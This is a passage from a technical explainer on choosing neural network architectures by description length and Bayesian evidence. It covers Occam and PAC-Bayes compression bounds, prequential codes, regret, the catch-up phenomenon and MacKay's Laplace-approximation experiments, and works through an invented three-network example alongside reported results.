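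To separate the effects of local connections and weight sharing, Neyshabur compared convolutional networks with two variants. One kept the local connections but gave each position its own weights, and the other connected every unit to all the units in the next layer. The deep networks had eight convolutional layers, and the shallow ones had a single, much wider one. Neyshabur measured the results on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes over the training data.

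| Connections | Parameters, deep | Test accuracy, deep | Parameters, shallow | Test accuracy, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 1.45 million | 89.8% | 138 million | 87.1% |
| Local, without sharing | 3.42 million | 86.1% | 147 million | 85.9% |
| Full | 256 million | 63.6% | 256 million | 78.6% |

Removing distant connections accounts for most of the improvement in both designs. Neyshabur then trained the shallow, fully connected network with a method that sets small weights to exactly zero. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.2%, and most of the remaining connections in its first layer were local, although the method isn't specific to images. He also found that, among four architectures, those that could fit the training data with the fewest parameters were the most accurate when enlarged to about a billion parameters. This suggests comparing architectures by the size of the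 smallest version that fits the training data, rather than the size of the version someone trained.

### From a short description to a guarantee

A short description can also guarantee that a network's error on new data will be close to its training error. If B bits are enough to describe a classifier in a code that someone fixed before seeing the training data, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

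generalization gap ≤ √( (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

where N is the number of training examples. This is often called the Occam bound.

The proof starts with one classifier fixed in advance, for which the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most e^(−2Nε²). We allow each classifier with a B-bit description a failure probability of δ × 2^−B. If no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ, so the guarantee holds for every classifier at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting e^(−2Nε²) equal to δ × 2^−B and solving for ε gives the bound.

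With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the description of the weights can take at most about 1,440 bits if the bound is to guarantee a gap of no more than 10 percentage points. That is 0.024 bits per weight for the invented small network, 0.005 for the middle one and 0.00013 for the large one. Achieving a shorter total description than guessing is much easier. If the small network's weights took 2.65 bits each, its total description would be about as long as guessing, but the bound on its gap would be 105 percentage points, too large to guarantee anything.

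### How far image networks compress

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) gave the first useful guarantee of this kind for a network large enough to classify the photographs in ImageNet. They pruned a trained network by setting many of its weights to zero, rounded the rest to a short list of values and compressed the result. They then applied a PAC-Bayes bound, a tighter relative of the Occam bound that also allows for noisy weights. As in the bits-back argument, a network that tolerates noise in its weights has a shorter effective description.

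Pruning removed 98.5% of the weights from a network with 431,000 parameters that reads MNIST digits. The compressed network took 8.1 kilobytes, or an effective 6.2 after the allowance for noise, and the bound guaranteed an error below 46%. For ImageNet, the effective size was 350 kilobytes and the bound guaranteed an error below 96.5%. That is better than chance, since guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, but the pruned network's actual validation error was about 40%.

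Four years later, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much shorter descriptions by allowing training to move the weights from their random starting values only along a limited number of random directions. The receiver can generate the starting weights and the directions from the same random seed, so the sender only has to send the distance moved along each direction. For CIFAR-10, they used 3,500 directions and rounded each distance to one of seven values.

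| Dataset | Compressed size | Guaranteed upper limit on error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 kilobytes | 11.6% | 90% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 kilobytes | 32.8% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 kilobytes | 58.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 kilobytes | 94.6% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, pruning instead of using random directions gave a size of 57.8 kilobytes and a bound of 100%. A measured description length is therefore only an upper limit, and a better code may be many times shorter.

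Lotfi and colleagues also compared a convolutional and a fully connected network with 500,000 parameters each. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroyed the local patterns that filters rely on, the fully connected network had the better bound. When they shuffled the labels, neither network had a bound below 100%. This was unavoidable, because a short network that fits the labels is a short description of them, and almost no random labelling has one.

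Their results also include a real two-part code for the labels of 50,000 images in ten classes, the same numbers as in the invented example. The raw labels take 20.3 kilobytes. With the best network, the total is 8.6 kilobytes, including the network's weights, so a two-part code can be much shorter than one based on guessing.

However, when Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of one convolutional design, the bound was best for a network with slightly more parameters than training images, while the total description was shortest for a larger network. They call this difference curious and do not explain it, but part of the reason may be that the two criteria penalize mistakes differently. In the plain Occam bound at this scale, correcting one training image offsets about 1.5 extra bits in the description of the weights. In a two-part code, a confident mistake can add many bits, so correcting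 it can justify a longer description of the weights.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks also tend to have lower test errors than the one the bound selects. They suggest that a better compression scheme might remove this conflict by compressing large networks to fewer bits than small ones. Under their own scheme, wider networks shrank by a larger factor but still took slightly more bits in total.

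### Where the tightness comes from

These bounds add a penalty for complexity to the training error of the compressed network. Zhang and Louis found that most of the bound came from the training error, which rose towards the compressed network's test error as the training set grew. Because an ordinary network of this kind can fit its training data almost perfectly, they argue that the bound reflects the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes.

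The published figures for CIFAR-10 support this. For a network compressed to 1.2 kilobytes and trained on 50,000 images, the plain Occam bound allows a gap of about 26 percentage points between the error on training images and the error on new ones. The reported limit on the error for new images is 58.2%, so the compressed network must get roughly a third of its training images wrong. A bound on such degraded copies would be of little use for choosing between the invented middle and large networks, whose errors are about 6%.

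They also found that the complexity penalty stayed almost the same as the training set grew, and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10. This criticism is weaker, because they appear to have held the number of random directions fixed along each curve, and that number largely determines the length of the code. When Lotfi and colleagues chose the number of directions separately for each dataset, the compressed size rose from 0.4 kilobytes for MNIST to 4.1 kilobytes for CIFAR-100. So the length can reflect the difficulty of a task, but only if someone adjusts the code to that task.

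### Training on description length directly

All of these image networks came from ordinary training on the loss, with compression added. Some researchers have instead searched for the network with the shortest total description. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) writes each weight as a fraction and counts the bits for its sign, numerator and denominator. In this encoding, 0.1 is 1/10 and takes about 12 bits, while 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000 and takes 57. Weight decay would penalize 0.02234 less because it is smaller.

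*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of code to compare description length with the two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). The network had to predict each next symbol in strings from formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

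For each language, they added a network that solved the task perfectly to a population of random networks. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly altered networks at random and kept those that scored better. This tested whether each scoring rule would keep the perfect solution or replace it. The table shows how much the final network's test loss exceeded the lowest possible value.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
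|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The negative figure is possible because the test set only approximates the full language. Most of the networks from the L1, L2 and unpenalized searches gave some correct symbols a probability of zero, which makes the log loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with a tiny probability, and the exact percentages depend on this correction. The search that minimized description length produced such zeros on only one of the six languages. It also shortened some of the perfect networks they had built by hand. For nested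 sums, the network's description fell from 967 bits to 431 with no loss of accuracy.

Description length again did well when the search could change only the weights. Its test loss was within 0.8% of the lowest possible value on all six languages, while L2's was 39.3% above it on the fragment of English. This is good evidence that small weights are not the same as simple weights, at least when a short, exact solution exists.

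Image classification is different, because nobody knows an exact rule for telling cats from ships, let alone one that fits in a few hundred bits. The method is also hard to scale. Gradient descent cannot minimize the length of a fraction, because that length does not change smoothly with the fraction's value. Each genetic search ran on about 250 processor cores for up to two days, even though the networks were far smaller than the invented small network.

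## Counting the bits needed to predict the labels in sequence

The prequential code sends only labels, whereas a two-part code has to describe the weights, which makes its length depend on how well they compress. "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential", and the code builds on work that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1984.

### How the code works

As with the two-part code, the receiver starts with only the images. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the architecture, the training program, the random seed and the division of the data into blocks.

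1. The sender sends the labels of the first block at the cost of guessing, which is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per label when there are ten classes.
2. Both of them train the network on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the labels of the next block using the trained network's probabilities, so each label costs its log loss in bits. The receiver has an identical network and can decode them.
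4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until every label has arrived.

The sender doesn't need to send the weights, because the receiver can compute them from the earlier labels and the shared seed. In practice, researchers compare architectures without transmitting anything. They train each one on larger and larger portions of the data, measure the log loss on the next block each time, and add up the losses.

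The sender encodes each label before the network trains on it, so memorizing labels does not shorten the code. An image network can memorize random labels but cannot compress them, so the code length, unlike the parameter count, distinguishes true labels from random ones.

Under this criterion, an architecture does well if it predicts accurately after seeing few examples. Parameters count against it only if they slow its learning.

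### The code length of the invented networks

The table applies the code to the small and large networks in the invented example.

| Invented example: labels | Small network, bits per label | Small network, running total | Large network, bits per label | Large network, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 3.32 | 1,661 | 3.32 | 1,661 |
| 501–1,000 | 2.40 | 2,861 | 2.60 | 2,961 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.00 | 4,861 | 2.10 | 5,061 |
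| 2,001–4,000 | 1.60 | 8,061 | 1.60 | 8,261 |
| 4,001–8,000 | 1.30 | 13,261 | 1.20 | 13,061 |
| 8,001–16,000 | 1.05 | 21,661 | 0.85 | 19,861 |
| 16,001–32,000 | 0.85 | 35,261 | 0.55 | 28,661 |
| 32,001–50,000 | 0.70 | 47,861 | 0.35 | 34,961 |

Guessing the labels takes 166,096 bits, so both invented networks compress them well. The large network's code is 12,900 bits shorter than the small one's, although it has 183 times as many parameters. AIC and BIC both ranked the small network higher.

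The regret is the code length minus the final network's total training loss. It is the number of extra bits needed to send the labels to someone who does not already have the final weights. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret it as the amount of information about the labels that the weights contain. The invented small network has a training loss of 7,213 bits and a regret of 40,648 bits. The invented large network has a training loss of 72 bits and a regret of 34,889 bits, or 0.003 bits per weight.

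### Code lengths of real image networks

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Figures that begin with "over" include only the bits needed to encode the weights, not the labels.

| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | MNIST, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
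| Pruned and rounded weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Distances along random directions | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Noisy weights (bits-back) | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The paper also gives a slightly lower figure of 22,200 bits for noisy weights on MNIST, which would not change the order. The prequential code is by far the shortest on MNIST and about half the length of the next best on CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues' later two-part code for the CIFAR-10 labels takes 8.6 kilobytes, or about 70,000 bits, which is still about 50% longer than the prequential code.

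Classical theory does not predict such a large difference. With a fixed number of identifiable parameters and plenty of data, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length, which includes the BIC penalty. Deep networks usually meet none of these conditions. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why noisy weights did so badly. They suspected that the method approximates the ideal distribution over weights poorly, and found that changing the prior made little difference.

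The choice of code also changed the choice of network. Coding with noisy weights favored small convolutional networks, smaller than validation would have chosen. The shortest prequential code for CIFAR-10 came from a version of VGG with 13 convolutional layers. Someone who applies the razor by counting bits could therefore choose either a small, inaccurate network or a large, accurate one, depending on the code.

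### The catch-up problem

The total code length includes the extra bits from early mistakes, which may no longer matter. In the invented example, the small network's total after 4,000 labels is 200 bits lower than the large one's, so choosing by code length would select the small network. But after training on those 4,000 images, the large network has the lower loss on the next block, 1.2 bits per label against 1.3. Someone with 4,000 training images and a separate validation set would choose the large network for future use, even though its total doesn't match the small network's until 6,000 labels.

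van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, named this the catch-up phenomenon. They demonstrated it by predicting the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One model used only the previous character and the other used the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The more complex model then predicted better, but its total did not catch up until about 310,000 characters. For 210,000 characters, anyone choosing by the total would have used the worse predictor.

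They solve this by allowing the model to change partway through. They assign a prior probability to each sequence of models, such as "the simple model for 100,000 characters, then the complex one", rather than to each model. They then select the model most likely to be the right one for the next prediction. They prove that, under broad conditions, this method finds the true model if it is among the candidates, as BIC does, and also learns to predict as fast as possible, as AIC does. The results cover statistical models such as histograms and do not automatically extend to deep networks.

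Blier and Ollivier saw the same delay on CIFAR-10. VGG was predicting better than guessing after about 1,000 labels, but its running total of bits did not fall below that of guessing until 5,000 labels. Switching between guessing, a small convolutional network and two versions of VGG shortened the code from 45,300 bits to 34,600. Using VGG alone, but choosing how long to train it before each block, gave 34,900 bits. Since VGG alone did almost as well once training could stop earlier, the slow start seems to have come mostly from training too long on too few images.

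Varying only the training time is better for choosing an architecture, because a code that switches between architectures does not give any one of them a score. In the invented example, the problem matters at 4,000 labels but not at 50,000, by which point switching would save only 200 bits out of almost 35,000.

### Correcting overconfidence

Besides stopping early, another way to prevent large losses on small training sets is temperature calibration, which Bornschein and colleagues used. As a large network overfits, its error on new images usually levels off, but its log loss keeps rising because it assigns higher probabilities to the wrong labels it predicts. Calibration divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This doesn't change which output is highest, so the predicted labels stay the same.

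A hypothetical two-class network is wrong on 6% of images and always gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Each label it gets wrong takes about 10 bits to encode, and the average loss is 0.60 bits per label. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the probability to 0.969. Labels it gets right then take slightly more bits, but those it gets wrong take only about 5, so the average falls to 0.34 bits. Without calibration, the code length would include a large penalty for overconfidence, which is easy to fix.

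To keep the code valid, the temperature must depend only on labels already sent. Bornschein and colleagues set aside a tenth of those labels to choose the temperature and trained on the rest. This let them assign a code length to a single large architecture without switching to smaller ones at the start. They estimated the code length from the area under the curve of held-out loss against training-set size.

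On MNIST, the code for the labels was 3,057 nats shorter with a convolutional network than with a fully connected network trained with dropout. Dropout shortened the fully connected network's code by 254 nats. On ImageNet, the code was about 87,000 nats shorter with a 101-layer residual network than with a 50-layer one, and another 37,000 nats shorter with a 152-layer network. The uncertainty in each ImageNet comparison was under 20,000 nats. So for these residual networks, a version of the razor that counts bits favors greater depth.

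Totals like these can make a small advantage look decisive. The 254 nats for dropout average about 0.004 nats per label over 60,000 labels. The 37,000 nats for ImageNet average about 0.03 nats per label over 1.28 million labels.

### Breaking a tie with the learning curve

The prequential code could help choose between the invented middle and large networks, which the validation set cannot separate, because it compares them at every training-set size. Gaps between architectures are often widest at medium sizes. With very few images, every network predicts little better than guessing, and with unlimited data, Bornschein and colleagues expect all sufficiently large and well-trained networks to approach the same lowest possible loss.

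Bornschein and colleagues also found that networks did not need to be small to do well on small training sets. On ImageNet, a residual network with 16 times the standard number of parameters did no worse than the standard one, even when trained on about 2.3 images per class. About the same width was close to optimal for both 10,000 and 1.2 million training images.

However, performance on 1,000 images matters to someone with 50,000 only if it predicts performance on 50,000. If the ranking of the middle and large networks is stable, as conjectured, their earlier results are further evidence about which is better at 50,000. If their curves cross, as those of the invented small and large networks do, the total combines useful evidence with an early advantage that no longer matters. Plotting both curves shows whether they cross, so it is more informative than comparing two totals.

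### Regret and the generalization gap

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues tested whether regret tracks the generalization gap. They divided each training set into up to 40 blocks and continued training from the previous block's weights instead of restarting from random weights each time.

The CIFAR-10 experiment started with 540 networks and kept those with a training accuracy above 85%. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether the gap was measured in log loss or in error. Its Kendall rank correlation with the gap in log loss was 0.68, which means that it put about 84% of pairs of networks in the right order. An estimate of how much information the weights held about the training data had much weaker correlations with the gap, 0.25 for log loss and 0.08 for error. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, regret's correlations with the gap were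 also above 0.9.

This is weaker evidence about architectures than the number of networks suggests. The 540 CIFAR-10 runs used only three architectures, all residual networks of the same design but with different depths. The runs otherwise differed in weight decay, batch size, random seed and subset of 15,000 images. On CIFAR-100, 84 of the 99 runs varied the weight decay or dropout of a single 34-layer network, and only the other 15 compared five depths. A high correlation across all the runs could therefore hide a poor ranking of the architectures.

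Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which cannot be a description length. Heavy weight decay had left them badly underfitted, with training accuracy below 25%. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training procedure often produces. But the proof assumes that the network fits its training labels closely and that many different labellings could have led to the same weights, a condition nobody can check directly.

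They also derive a guarantee about test error, but it is far too loose to use here, so the case for regret rests on the measured correlations. At 95% confidence, the guarantee multiplies the average regret by 40. For the invented large network, this would be about 28 bits per image. Guessing a label takes only 3.32 bits, so the guarantee would allow almost any error rate.

### A small gap can accompany a high error

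Even a perfect measure of the generalization gap would not be enough to choose a network. Guessing has no gap, because it does equally badly on training images and new ones. Its regret is also zero, so anyone choosing by lowest regret would prefer guessing to all three invented networks.

A related measure makes the connection clearer. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's loss on new data instead of its training loss:

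excess description length = code length − n × (test loss per example)

where n is the number of training examples. They developed it to measure how much a language model learns from fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) that carries over to new data. With random labels, the expected value is zero, because nothing the network learns helps on new examples. Regret behaves very differently. If a network memorizes random labels perfectly, its training loss is zero and its regret is the entire code length.

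Subtracting one definition from the other gives

regret / n = generalization gap in log loss + excess description length / n

so regret contains the gap that Yang and colleagues used it to predict. Some of their correlation is therefore built in. This does not make the result empty, since the excess description length could have varied enough to hide the gap, but it does make a high correlation less surprising. It also shows that regret is less independent of held-out data than it seems. The calculation needs no separate test set because each block serves as one before the network trains on it.

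To compare the measures in the invented example, suppose the final small network has a loss of 0.65 bits per new image and the final large one has a loss of 0.30.

| Invented example | Code length (bits) | Regret (bits) | Excess description length (bits) | Gap in log loss, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 47,861 | 40,648 | 15,361 | 0.51 bits |
| Large network | 34,961 | 34,889 | 19,961 | 0.30 bits |
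| Guessing | 166,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The invented large network has less regret than the small one but a higher excess description length. Its weights hold less information about the training labels, and more of that information helps on new images. But a high excess description length is not a reason to choose a network either. If the large network's early mistakes had added 5,000 bits and its final test loss had been the same, its excess description length would be 5,000 bits higher. Of the three quantities, only the code length increases with both slow learning and poor prediction, so it is the one to use for choosing a network.

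### Learning curves as a measure of the data

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same calculation to measure epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Formally, epiplexity is the length of the model in the shortest two-part code that runs within a fixed time. A quick estimate is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. The paper proposes epiplexity for choosing training data, where more structure can be an advantage, while description length is for choosing models when the data are fixed.

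One of their experiments shows why the area alone is a poor measure of how well a network predicts. They trained networks to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. With one rule, the loss fell quickly to its lowest level, while with another, whose results looked random, it never fell. Epiplexity was low in both cases, although the networks had mastered the first task and learned nothing about the second. With a third rule, which produced complex but partly predictable patterns, the loss kept falling as training continued, and epiplexity was high.

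Finzi and colleagues also warn against treating the area as an exact description length for the model. It is the difference between two code lengths, either of which could be longer than necessary, so it is not an upper limit on the model's true description length. For a stricter measure, they use requential coding, in which a "student" network trains on artificial data drawn from a "teacher" network and the code length counts only the difference between their predictions at each step. The prequential estimate was usually several times larger than the requential one, though both mostly ranked the datasets in the same order by amount of structure.

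*Requential Coding* (2026) reports much shorter descriptions of generative models (models that produce data such as text) than earlier methods gave, and the advantage grows with model size. The length does not depend on the parameter count. But the code describes the student, so the teacher still lacks an exact description. Computing the code also takes two to ten times as long as computing the prequential estimate. The results support the view that large models can have short descriptions, but the paper does not test whether choosing the architecture with the shorter description lowers the error.

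### What the comparison costs

The prequential code requires training each architecture repeatedly. The invented example needs seven training runs per network, on sets that double in size from 500 to 32,000 images. If computing time is proportional to the number of images, the seven runs together take 1.27 times as long as one run on all 50,000. If every run takes the same number of steps, they take seven times as long. Calculating the regret requires another run on the full set.

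Using more blocks usually shortens the code, because the network predicting each label has trained on more of the earlier ones, but it also takes more computing. With up to 40 blocks and only 15,000 images, Yang and colleagues typically needed 6 to 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each CIFAR-10 run. At that rate, the 540 runs would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,500 processor hours. A fair comparison between two networks also requires using the same blocks for both, because changing the block boundaries changes the total code length.

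The order of the images matters too. If someone sorted the invented training set by class, the first 500 images would all belong to one class and give the network no basis for predicting any other. Shuffling prevents this, but the bit count still varies somewhat from one shuffle to another. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order for every comparison or averaging over several orders. Averaging over five orders would take five times as much computation.

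Finally, the code length depends on both the architecture and its training recipe. Blier and Ollivier trained VGG with two recipes, and the one that used altered copies of the images and batch normalization (rescaling the values inside the network during training) gave a shorter code. A high learning rate can lower the final test loss while making early predictions worse, so a recipe that works well on 50,000 images may lengthen the code by doing badly on 500. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same training procedure when comparing models. But if that procedure suits one architecture better than another, it is fairer to give each the same amount of tuning.

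Tuning adds very little to the code length. Telling the receiver which of 30 settings to use takes 4.9 bits, and choosing a new setting before each of the seven trained blocks takes 34. Both are tiny next to the 12,900 bits that separate the invented small and large networks. Pretrained weights can distort a comparison much more. If the sender and receiver both start with a network already trained on millions of other images, the code for the new labels may be very short, but its length leaves out everything the network learned beforehand. Comparing that network with one that starts from random weights would mostly measure the benefit of the earlier training.

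## Comparing architectures by Bayesian evidence

The length of a prequential code depends on how someone trains the network at each stage. Bayesian evidence leaves training out of the definition. It is the probability of getting the observed training labels from an architecture whose weights come at random from its prior:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) P(w | H) dw

D stands for the training labels, w for a setting of all the weights, and H for the model. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* defines a model as an architecture together with its prior, so one architecture with two priors counts as two models. If two models are equally plausible before the labels are seen, the ratio of their evidences gives the odds between them afterwards.

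The formula has no explicit penalty for complexity, but it still disfavors flexible models because the probabilities a model gives to all possible labellings must add up to one. Four images with two classes have 16 possible labellings. Suppose a rigid model can produce only two of them, each with probability ½, while a flexible model gives all 16 the same probability of 1/16. If the true labelling is one of the rigid model's two, the evidence favors the rigid model by 8 to 1. If it is one of the other 14, the rigid model's evidence is zero.

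### Best fit times the Occam factor

For a model with one parameter, the integral is roughly the height of a peak times its width. This gives

evidence ≈ (probability of the labels at the best setting) × (posterior width / prior width)

where the prior width is the range of values that were plausible before the data and the posterior width is the range that remains plausible afterwards. The ratio of the widths is the Occam factor.

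Suppose adding a parameter multiplies the probability of the labels by e⁵, or 148, but the data narrow the parameter's range a thousandfold. The evidence is then multiplied by 148/1,000, so the odds are 0.15 to 1 and the smaller model is preferred. If the range had narrowed only a hundredfold, the odds would have been 1.5 to 1 in favor of the larger model. A parameter that the data do not narrow at all has an Occam factor of one and does not lower the evidence, whereas AIC and BIC penalize it as much as any other parameter.

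With many parameters, the factors multiply. The two-part code's limits on bits per weight also apply to the evidence, because the log evidence exactly equals the average log probability of the labels over the posterior, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior. The negative of this is the length of the bits-back code when its distribution over weights is the true posterior. Any other distribution gives a longer code, so the 89,000 bits that Blier and Ollivier needed for the CIFAR-10 labels with noisy weights are an upper bound on that network's negative log evidence, and possibly a very loose one.

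### Evidence as a sum of forecasts

The evidence also measures how well a model predicts the labels one at a time. By the product rule of probability,

log P(D) = log P(d₁) + log P(d₂ | d₁) + log P(d₃ | d₁, d₂) + …

Suppose a model has one parameter p, the unknown probability of "yes", with every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible at the start, and the first three labels are all "yes". The model assigns probability 1/2 to the first label, 2/3 to the second and 3/4 to the third. The product is 1/4, which is also the average of p³ over all values of p. A model that fixes p at 1/2 assigns the same labels a probability of only 1/8.

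The prequential code uses a similar sum, but each of its predictions comes from one trained network. In the evidence, each prediction is an average over all weight settings, weighted by how plausible they are given the earlier labels. Reordering the labels changes the individual terms in the evidence but not their sum.

The evidence is therefore closely related to cross-validation. Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log evidence is equivalent to leaving out p examples, predicting them from the rest, and averaging the log score over every possible held-out set and every value of p. For the invented training set, p runs from 1 to 50,000. At half of these values the model learns from fewer than 25,000 images, and at some from fewer than ten. Someone who will train on all 50,000 has little reason to care how well the model predicts after seeing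 fewer than ten, yet those values of p count as much as the ones that leave nearly the full set for training.

### The Laplace approximation

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for an ordinary neural network. Sampling weights at random from the prior doesn't help, because practically no random setting fits the labels. The usual method is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell-shaped peak:

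1. Train the network with weight decay of strength α, which corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with variance 1/α for each weight.
2. At the trained weights, find the curvature λᵢ of the training loss in each direction.
3. Compute the log evidence as

−(training loss) − (α/2) × (sum of squared weights) − ½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ/α)

The last two terms are the logarithm of the Occam factor. In direction i, the posterior is narrower than the prior by a factor of √(1 + λᵢ/α). With α = 1 and the curvatures 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 from the example of effective parameters, the five directions reduce the log evidence by 2.31, 1.20, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.005 nats, or 3.9 nats in total. The directions that the data barely determine contribute very little of this.

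MacKay justifies the bell-shaped approximation by the central limit theorem, so it should improve as data accumulate. Thodberg, in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, reports MacKay's view that the approximation is good with at least three training examples per weight. By that standard, the hypothetical small network would need 180,000 images, the middle one 810,000 and the large one 33 million, but they have only 50,000.

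When data are this scarce, the posterior has many peaks and long flat ridges, so a single Gaussian approximates it poorly. Some peaks are equivalent copies, produced by reordering the hidden units or, if the activation function is odd (like tanh), by flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit. Thodberg therefore multiplies the evidence for a network with one layer of h such units by h! × 2^h, which adds 22 nats to the log evidence for ten units and 28 for twelve. There is no such formula for peaks that correspond to different functions.

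Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, illustrate the Laplace approximation's error with a model that has one parameter, w, and predicts sin(w). Since the sine repeats, widening the prior brings in more equally good values of w, and the true evidence stays about constant. The Laplace approximation accounts for only one of the resulting peaks in the posterior, so its estimate keeps falling as the prior widens. Rewriting the same functions in terms of different parameters can also change the estimate, although it doesn't change the true evidence.

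For large networks, programs also simplify the Hessian, keeping only its diagonal or breaking it into blocks that are products of smaller matrices. More accurate sampling methods exist, but Lotfi and colleagues knew of no one who had successfully used them to estimate the evidence of networks with millions of parameters.

### MacKay's robot arm

The method began with much smaller networks. In work published in 1992, MacKay trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the position of a robot arm's hand from the angles of its two joints. This is a regression task, in which the outputs are numbers instead of classes, and he had 200 training pairs. The procedure was as follows:

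1. Train the network with some initial rate of weight decay.
2. Compute γ, the number of well-determined parameters, and reset the decay rate α to γ divided by the sum of squared weights. Adjust the assumed noise level in a similar way.
3. Alternate between training and resetting until both settle.
4. Compute the evidence from the curvatures at the end.
5. Repeat with other numbers of hidden units and other random starts.

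The evidence peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units, but at first it agreed poorly with test error. The two agreed well only when MacKay set weight decay separately for three groups of parameters: the input-to-hidden weights, the hidden unit biases, and the output weights and biases.

A change of units shows why a single decay rate for all the weights is a bad idea. If someone records the joint angles in degrees instead of radians, every input is 57 times as large, so the input weights must be 57 times smaller to compute the same function, while the biases and output weights stay the same. With a single decay rate, the penalty on that function depends on the units, but separate rates can be adjusted to suit either.

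In his shorter paper, MacKay plots a hundred networks of varying complexity trained on one interpolation problem. The networks with the lowest training error did not have the lowest test error, and he calls the correlation between evidence and test error "extremely good". He concedes that nobody had established a theoretical link between the two. He treats a poor correlation as a sign that something is wrong with the model, as was the case with the shared decay rate.

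MacKay also pointed out that two networks can compute the same function and still have different evidence. A network with units it doesn't need can make the same predictions as a smaller one while its prior spreads probability over many more functions. The evidence would favor one of these networks even though no test set could distinguish them. Because their predictions are the same, the difference in evidence has no bearing on which will make fewer mistakes.

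### Meat samples and classifiers

Thodberg applied MacKay's method to networks that estimate the fat content of minced pork from the light that passes through it. The networks had ten inputs and 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 hidden units. Those with high evidence had low test errors. Because the estimates of evidence are uncertain, Thodberg averaged the predictions of the 12 networks with three hidden units and a log evidence above −270, rather than picking a single network. The average had a test error 6% below that of its typical member and 21% below that of a non-Bayesian method that stopped training early.

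Thodberg also charged for the choice of which connections to keep. If a pruned network keeps a fraction φ of m possible connections, the cost is

−m [φ ln φ + (1 − φ) ln(1 − φ)] nats

With ten inputs and six hidden units there are 60 possible connections, and keeping half of them lowers the log evidence by 42 nats. Pruning is worthwhile only if it improves the rest of the log evidence by more than that. On the meat data it did not, and the pruned networks also had slightly higher test errors. On artificial data from a sparsely connected network, the evidence correctly favored pruning. This is a fairly demanding check, because the evidence favored opposite choices on the two problems and was right both times.

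For classification, MacKay wrote a companion paper in which the log loss takes the place of the squared error. There is no noise level to estimate, but the predictions need more care, since averaging over plausible weights makes them less extreme. If a two-class network's logit has a mean of a and a standard deviation of s across the posterior, the averaged probability is approximately

σ( a / √(1 + πs²/8) )

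where σ converts a logit to a probability. A logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when the weights are certain. With s = 2, the probability drops to 0.87. The effect resembles temperature calibration, except that the correction differs from one image to the next and is strongest where the data say least about the answer.

### Priors for networks of any width

The evidence peak at 10 to 12 units depends on the priors, although it looks like an effect of Occam's razor. The statistician Radford Neal showed in 1994 that, with suitably scaled priors, a network doesn't have to be small to avoid overfitting.

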